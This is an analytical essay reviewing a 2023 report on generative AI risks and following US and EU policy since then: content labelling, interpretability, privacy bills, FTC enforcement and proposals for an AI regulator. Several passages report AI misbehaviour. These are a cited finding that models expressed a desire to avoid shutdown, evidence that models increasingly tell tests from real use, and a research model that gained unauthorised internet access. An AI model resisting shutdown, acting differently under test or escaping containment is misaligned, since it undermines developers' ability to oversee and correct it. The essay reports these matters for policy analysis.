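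This arrangement resembles the prescription system more than the approval of a new drug. The main remaining difference is that a drug regulator can refuse a manufacturer's evidence, whereas OpenAI still decides for itself whether to release a model, even if an assessor publishes criticism of it.

### Labelling AI-generated content

Barrett and Hendrix ask developers to mark AI-generated content when they produce it and to improve the tools that detect it. The three main techniques fail in different ways.

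Watermarking puts a hidden statistical signal into the content. In a method for text that University of Maryland researchers published in early 2023, a program splits the model's vocabulary into two halves before each new token, using a secret rule, and makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing. Someone who knows the rule can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 of them, give or take 7, so a text with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. The signal is weak in short texts, and paraphrasing can remove it. It also depends on the developer's cooperation, and anybody who runs an open model can simply leave it out. (The researchers could do this work, Solaiman pointed out to Hendrix, because Meta had made a model called OPT available to them.)

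A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file, stating which tool made the file and who edited it later. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which the report mentions, develops a standard for such records. The signature makes a record hard to forge, but a screenshot leaves the record behind, so a missing record doesn't prove anything about how a file was made.

The third technique, a classifier, needs no cooperation from the developer. It is a program trained on examples of human and AI writing to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text. OpenAI released a free one in January 2023. Barrett and Hendrix note that it caught only 26% of AI-written text, but they omit that it also wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text in OpenAI's own evaluation.

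Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through this classifier, and students used AI to write 200 of them.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 52 | 148 | 200 |
| Written by a person | 72 | 728 | 800 |
| Total | 124 | 876 | 1,000 |

The classifier misses 148 of the AI essays, and 72 of the 124 students it flags are innocent. If half the essays had come from AI, the same classifier would have flagged 130 correctly and 45 wrongly. A teacher who doesn't know how common cheating is cannot know how likely a flag is to be correct. OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy on 20 July 2023, about three weeks after the report came out.

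Governments have since made labelling a legal requirement. The EU's AI Act requires developers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. California's AI Transparency Act, which the state legislature postponed to August 2026, requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. It does not cover text, the output that most concerned Barrett and Hendrix. China has required visible and hidden labels since September 2025.

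These laws will mostly affect honest users of well-known products. A fraudster or a maker of sexual deepfakes can choose an open model that adds no mark, so labels can do little about the most harmful uses. Labels are likely to help more with confusion, such as when a voter shares a synthetic image without realising it is synthetic.

### Interpretability and public research computing

The report makes two conflicting demands on interpretability. Barrett and Hendrix write that a risky technology "should not be unleashed on society" if its makers cannot account for its behaviour. In the next paragraph they say that companies can test systems for flaws such as racial bias "even before they are entirely understood", and should withhold a model if they cannot reliably filter out harmful content. The first rule would have taken every large language model off the market. They quote IBM's chief executive,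 Arvind Krishna, saying that anybody who calls a large AI model explainable "is not being completely truthful". The second rule would let a company sell a model it does not understand, provided the model passes these tests.

The report's drug comparison favours the second rule. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but it worked and its side effects were tolerable, which was what mattered to patients. Regulators ask for trials because they can show whether a drug is safe and effective even when no one knows how it works.

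But tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and a language model is used in far more situations than a painkiller. For example, the report cites a December 2022 finding by Anthropic researchers that training on human ratings could make models express "a greater desire to avoid shut down". Testing revealed this tendency but could not show where it came from, or whether a later and more capable model would act on it. Barrett and Hendrix guess that the models may have picked it up from science fiction. An explanation of how the model works would be most valuable for questions like these, which tests can't answer. A sensible version of their demand would probably require developers to understand a model better as the damage it could do grows, and accept testing alone in ordinary cases.

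Interpretability research has advanced since then. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found millions of patterns of activity inside one of their models that corresponded to recognisable concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they traced the steps behind particular answers and found, for instance, that the model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which falls far short of explaining a model's behaviour in general. The methods have some practical standing, since Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, specialises in interpretability.

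Barrett and Hendrix had thought the industry would probably not pay for a major research effort of this kind, but Anthropic's work is evidence against that prediction. They wanted the federal government to fund the research instead. Judea Pearl, an AI pioneer at the University of California, Los Angeles, had called for a "Manhattan Project" to make machines trustworthy and interpretable. Barrett and Hendrix made a more modest request. They asked Congress to give public and academic researchers more computing power, because only private companies could afford to build and test large models.

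The main public programme is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, which Solaiman had also recommended to Hendrix to narrow the gap. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers access to government supercomputers and to computing time donated by companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in contributions and Microsoft $20 million. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent version. The pilot lets academics study existing models, which is most of what interpretability research requires, but it does not give them the resources to build a competitor. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is more than twice the two companies' combined pledges. The pilot also makes public research partly dependent on donations from companies whose products the researchers may want to criticise.

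### Privacy law

The report's privacy recommendation names a bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have allowed companies to collect and use personal data only as needed to provide a service the customer had requested, or for one of 17 permitted purposes. People could have seen, corrected and deleted their data and refused targeted advertising. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would also have required the largest holders of data to assess the possible harms of their algorithms and submit the results to the FTC.

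Barrett and Hendrix argue that these rules would limit the privacy violations that come from training models on huge amounts of internet text. They probably expected too much, because the bill's definition of protected data left out publicly available information, which includes much of what developers scrape. The bill would have done more to protect users' conversations with chatbots, since users give those to the company directly.

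A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. The dispute was over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals can sue, two questions that have blocked privacy bills for years. The bill would have overridden most state laws, with exceptions, and California Democrats did not want to lose their state's stronger protections. It allowed individuals to sue after a two-year delay, but Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, still saw "major enforcement holes". Industry lobbyists and some Republicans wanted a weaker national standard.

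Cantwell tried again in April 2024 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee. Their American Privacy Rights Act borrowed from the earlier bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) explains. In June its sponsors removed the sections on civil rights and algorithms to win over Republicans, and many civil society groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still opposed the bill, and the committee cancelled its session on it. The bill expired in January 2025.

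House Republicans introduced the latest attempt, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would let people delete their data and opt out of its sale, but it is weaker on data collection, which matters most for AI. Companies could collect whatever is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose, so they could collect more by disclosing more purposes. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told a House hearing in June that few consumers read such policies and none can change them. The bill would override all related state laws and would not let individuals sue, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Even one Republican on the panel, Cliff Bentz, questioned what consent means online, since he often clicks "yes" without reading.

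Later that month, House members agreed to add some privacy and data-broker provisions to a children's internet safety bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). A general privacy law seems less likely than it did in 2022, when a bill had support from both parties. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP, who in September called the chance of passage before the end of the year "vanishingly small". He named catastrophic AI risk as one of the competing priorities.

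States have kept passing privacy laws without waiting for Congress. By June 2026, 22 states had them, and more take effect in 2027 and 2028. Each new law gives another state's legislators a reason to oppose a federal law that would override it.

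## The call for a federal regulator, and how the report was received

### Enforcing existing law

The report's first recommendation was for the FTC, the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and their state counterparts to apply existing criminal, consumer protection, privacy and antitrust law to AI companies, and to anyone who uses AI for fraud or cyberattacks. The government could begin doing this without new legislation from Congress. Barrett and Hendrix expected the resulting cases to show companies where the limits were and to deter the worst conduct.

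The FTC's main tool is a 1914 statute that prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial conduct. In March 2023 the agency warned on its business blog that the ban could apply to swindlers and also to developers who release potentially harmful products without taking reasonable measures to protect consumers.

In September 2024, late in the Biden administration, the FTC announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. Three of the cases involved deceptive business opportunities, which FTC staff called "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The case against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, was more ambitious. The FTC argued that Rytr acted unfairly by giving customers the means to "pollute" the market with fake reviews, as Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* explains. Rytr settled. Both Republican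 commissioners objected, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the agency cancelled the Rytr order, its first action under the plan. It concluded that the conduct it had alleged was not illegal and that the order had not benefited consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Although Rytr was a small company, the decision is relevant to the 2023 report because many of the harms in the report come from people misusing a tool, and the FTC had retreated from a theory that held the toolmaker responsible for such misuse.

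The FTC still pursues companies that lie about their own AI. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

The FTC has also proposed a use of the law against deception that Barrett and Hendrix did not foresee. In July 2026 it warned that companies which "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".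 If adopted, the proposal could discourage companies from obeying state laws meant to protect the public.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is much closer to what the report recommended. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reports that news of it came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. In October the FTC subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors.

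A subpoena does not prove that a company has done anything wrong. Anthropic had already warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC said people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but it did not name them. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the agency chose its targets for legal or political reasons, which makes its independence from the president important.

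### A branch of the FTC or a new agency

Barrett and Hendrix also wanted an agency that would supervise AI companies continuously. They started from their Center's earlier proposal for regulating social media. Under that plan, Congress would give the FTC money, technical staff and explicit authority over the platforms, comparable to the Securities and Exchange Commission's authority over the stock market. The First Amendment bars the government from deciding which posts a platform removes, so the FTC would look at procedures instead. It could require "procedurally adequate" moderation that matches the promises in a platform's own standards. For example, it might check that users get the appeals they were promised.

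Two other proposals went further. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wanted a separate Digital Platform Commission to protect consumers and promote competition. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution proposed an agency that would cover social media, online marketplaces, search, mobile app infrastructure and advertising technology. Barrett and Hendrix liked the broad scope of MacCarthy's proposal because Google and Microsoft operate in several of these industries at once. They would extend it to providers of general-purpose AI systems and put the regulator in a new branch of the FTC, though they would also accept a stand-alone agency.

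*Safeguarding AI* says much more about which companies the regulator would cover than about what it could do to them. The report says the regulator could have the authority over large language models that Altman had endorsed in the Senate, but does not say whether it would issue licences or on what grounds it could refuse one. Under the Center's procedural approach, a regulator can check that a developer ran the tests it promised without judging any of a chatbot's answers. But to decide whether the chatbot is safe, the regulator must decide which answers are unacceptable, and for disinformation and hate speech that raises the First Amendment problem again.

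A Supreme Court ruling has since limited how independent of the president either version could be. For 90 years a president could remove FTC commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to control it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of any similar commission from being removed without cause.

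A separate AI commission would therefore probably be no more independent than a branch of the FTC. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would hardly have. Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority including at least one vote from the minority party. Such rules would restrain a president but could also slow the agency, a serious drawback in regulating AI.

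### Whether the companies meant it

In May 2023 Brad Smith of Microsoft backed a new agency that would license "highly capable" models. A company would notify the government when it began testing, share the results, and keep monitoring the model after release. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI was too important not to regulate.

Barrett and Hendrix were sceptical. They asked why the companies were releasing models without a licence if the models were dangerous enough to need one, and answered "profits". They also saw calling for regulation that seemed unlikely to pass as an old way of avoiding demands for self-regulation. Meta had spent years urging the government to set rules on harmful content, which the First Amendment largely prevents, while its lobbyists quietly opposed bills on antitrust and legal liability. Barrett and Hendrix allowed that the AI companies might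 be sincere, but expected their support to waver "once specific proposals are on the table".

An early test came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress, a reasonable position but also a convenient one for the company, since Congress was not passing any. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

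By late 2026 the leaders of some companies were asking for more than general oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

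David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*. The term describes an agency that comes to serve the companies it regulates. Amodei's proposals are specific, so Barrett and Hendrix's complaint about empty rhetoric does not fit them well. Still, a chief executive's support for his own plan is weaker evidence than support for a bill that someone else wrote and that would cost his company money.

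### Bills and the override of state laws

At the May 2023 hearing, senators and witnesses had discussed the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency. Altman called the nuclear regulator "a great analogy". That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework for an independent body that would license advanced models. Congress did not enact it. States were already moving faster, with 191 AI-related bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, according to an industry count cited by the magazine Reason.

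Barrett and Hendrix had expected Republican opposition. They wrote that many in the party rejected new federal regulation on principle, and that some would not want to give President Biden a major bill to sign before the 2024 election. They advised supporters to prepare for a better political climate.

The Trump administration instead asked Congress to override state regulation of frontier AI development and not to create "any new federal rulemaking body". Existing agencies would regulate AI within their own sectors. In *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights agrees that frontier development is a natural subject for federal law, because it crosses state lines and affects national security. But it objects that the plan would remove the states' rules without putting federal ones in their place.

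In their place, the Great American AI Act would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing, and move it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Frontier companies would have to publish safety information and report incidents, and independent auditors would examine them under a scheme run by the center. The Institute for Law & AI describes the center's role as "quasi-regulatory". The role is narrower than that of the regulator Barrett and Hendrix wanted, with no general authority over search engines or social media, but the act is far more specific than their proposal about what the body would do.

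### The case against a new regulator

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to the idea of an AI agency before the 2023 report came out. Its Center for Data Innovation responded to Altman's hearing with *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision-Making* (2023). It argued that regulators need to know the industry more than the technology, because harm in consumer lending differs from harm in medicine, and that an agency for all AI would make as little sense as an agency for all human decisions.

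ITIF later applied this approach to 28 concerns about AI in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* and concluded that only four needed AI-specific regulation. Its answers were mixed for the concerns closest to the risks the report describes.

| Risk in the 2023 report | Closest concern on ITIF's list | ITIF's preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Election deepfakes | General regulation |
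| Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | AI policy short of regulation |
| Fraud | Fraud and identity theft | AI-specific regulation |
| Privacy violations | Leaks of personal training data | General policy short of regulation |
| Bias | Discrimination | AI policy short of regulation |

Other critics worry about how an agency would behave. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* warns that established companies would help write the first rules and that an agency covering every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator". AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford government approval far more easily than a start-up can. It also argues that an official certificate would give the public a false sense of security if developers cannot predict their own models' failures.

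The objection about sectors is convincing for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, since banking regulators already understand lending. It is less convincing for the company that makes the underlying model, because no banking or medical regulator is responsible for finding out whether a general-purpose model can help someone attack a power grid. Barrett and Hendrix wanted to cover the providers of such models, not every business that uses one. The worry about capture is a stronger objection to their proposal, because the largest companies were asking for licences. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) offers a possible solution. It rejects licensing as impractical and anti-competitive but still calls for a dedicated regulator to set and enforce standards.

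### Press coverage and influence

Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, covered the report within days and focused on what it meant for journalists in *Generative AI Might Make It Easier to Target Journalists, Researchers Say*. Barrett said in an interview for the article that AI would make it easier to harass reporters and dox them (publish their addresses or other private details). The report mentions doxing only in a quotation from DeepMind researchers about models that leak personal data. VOA Learning English's simplified version, *Researchers*, wrongly attributed Barrett's point to the report.

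The trade publication AIwire ran the Center's press release. Barrett and Hendrix also made their case in an opinion article in The Hill, *We must address the AI risks right in front of us today*. It lists six of the report's eight hazards, omitting the combined hazard of secrecy and premature release, and the decline of the news business. They still ask companies to disclose more and to test before release, which are remedies for the first omitted hazard. The article doesn't mention the news business at all, perhaps because none of the report's nine recommendations dealt with it directly.

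No law can be traced to the report from the available evidence. Bennet, MacCarthy and Altman had already made the main proposals for a regulator, and the transparency and privacy bills came from Congress, so a later bill that resembles the report may not have been influenced by it. In academic work, "Barrett et al., 2023" may refer instead to *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, an unrelated paper by the Stanford computer scientist Clark Barrett and many colleagues.

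### Present harms or existential risk

The best reason to start with present harms is that governments can learn from regulating them. Fraud and privacy violations have victims, so an agency can see whether a rule reduces the damage and change the rule if it does not. An agency might not learn whether a rule against a hypothetical superintelligence works until it is too late. Barrett and Hendrix also feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms.

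Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, has objected to similar arguments because he thinks both kinds of risk need attention. His objection challenges the idea that work on existential risk should wait for early rules on fraud or privacy, but it does not refute the case for those rules. The FTC can pursue scammers while other specialists study whether a model could escape its developers' control. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn how to prevent a disaster that might happen only once.

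Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence that the public does not simply trade one concern for the other. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where hearings and staff time are limited and one subject can displace another.

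The report's other premise, that large language models do not in themselves threaten humanity, has held up less well. Newport's argument was about a chatbot that produced text and stopped. An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model writes an instruction, software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input before it writes the next instruction. The model still works by predicting tokens, but software now uses those tokens to run programs and send messages. Barrett and Hendrix partly anticipated this, writing that the models of 2023 could not resist being turned off, but that an impulse to do so would be "infinitely more troubling" in a system able to act in the physical world.

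The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, although they were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes tests less reliable. The conclusion about human control supports the premise for the systems of early 2026, but it is a judgement about what those systems could do and does not imply that language models are inherently safe.

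Later that year, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The incident was a failure of containment at a leading developer, though far from an existential catastrophe.

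It also shows a weakness in the idea that rules for today's products will prepare governments for worse dangers. Outside testing and incident reports would help with both today's products and those dangers, but watermarks and privacy rights would do little to contain a model. Barrett and Hendrix also treated the laboratory as the safe place for an unproven system. A rule about release would not have applied to OpenAI's research model, which was still in the laboratory, though Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training might have.
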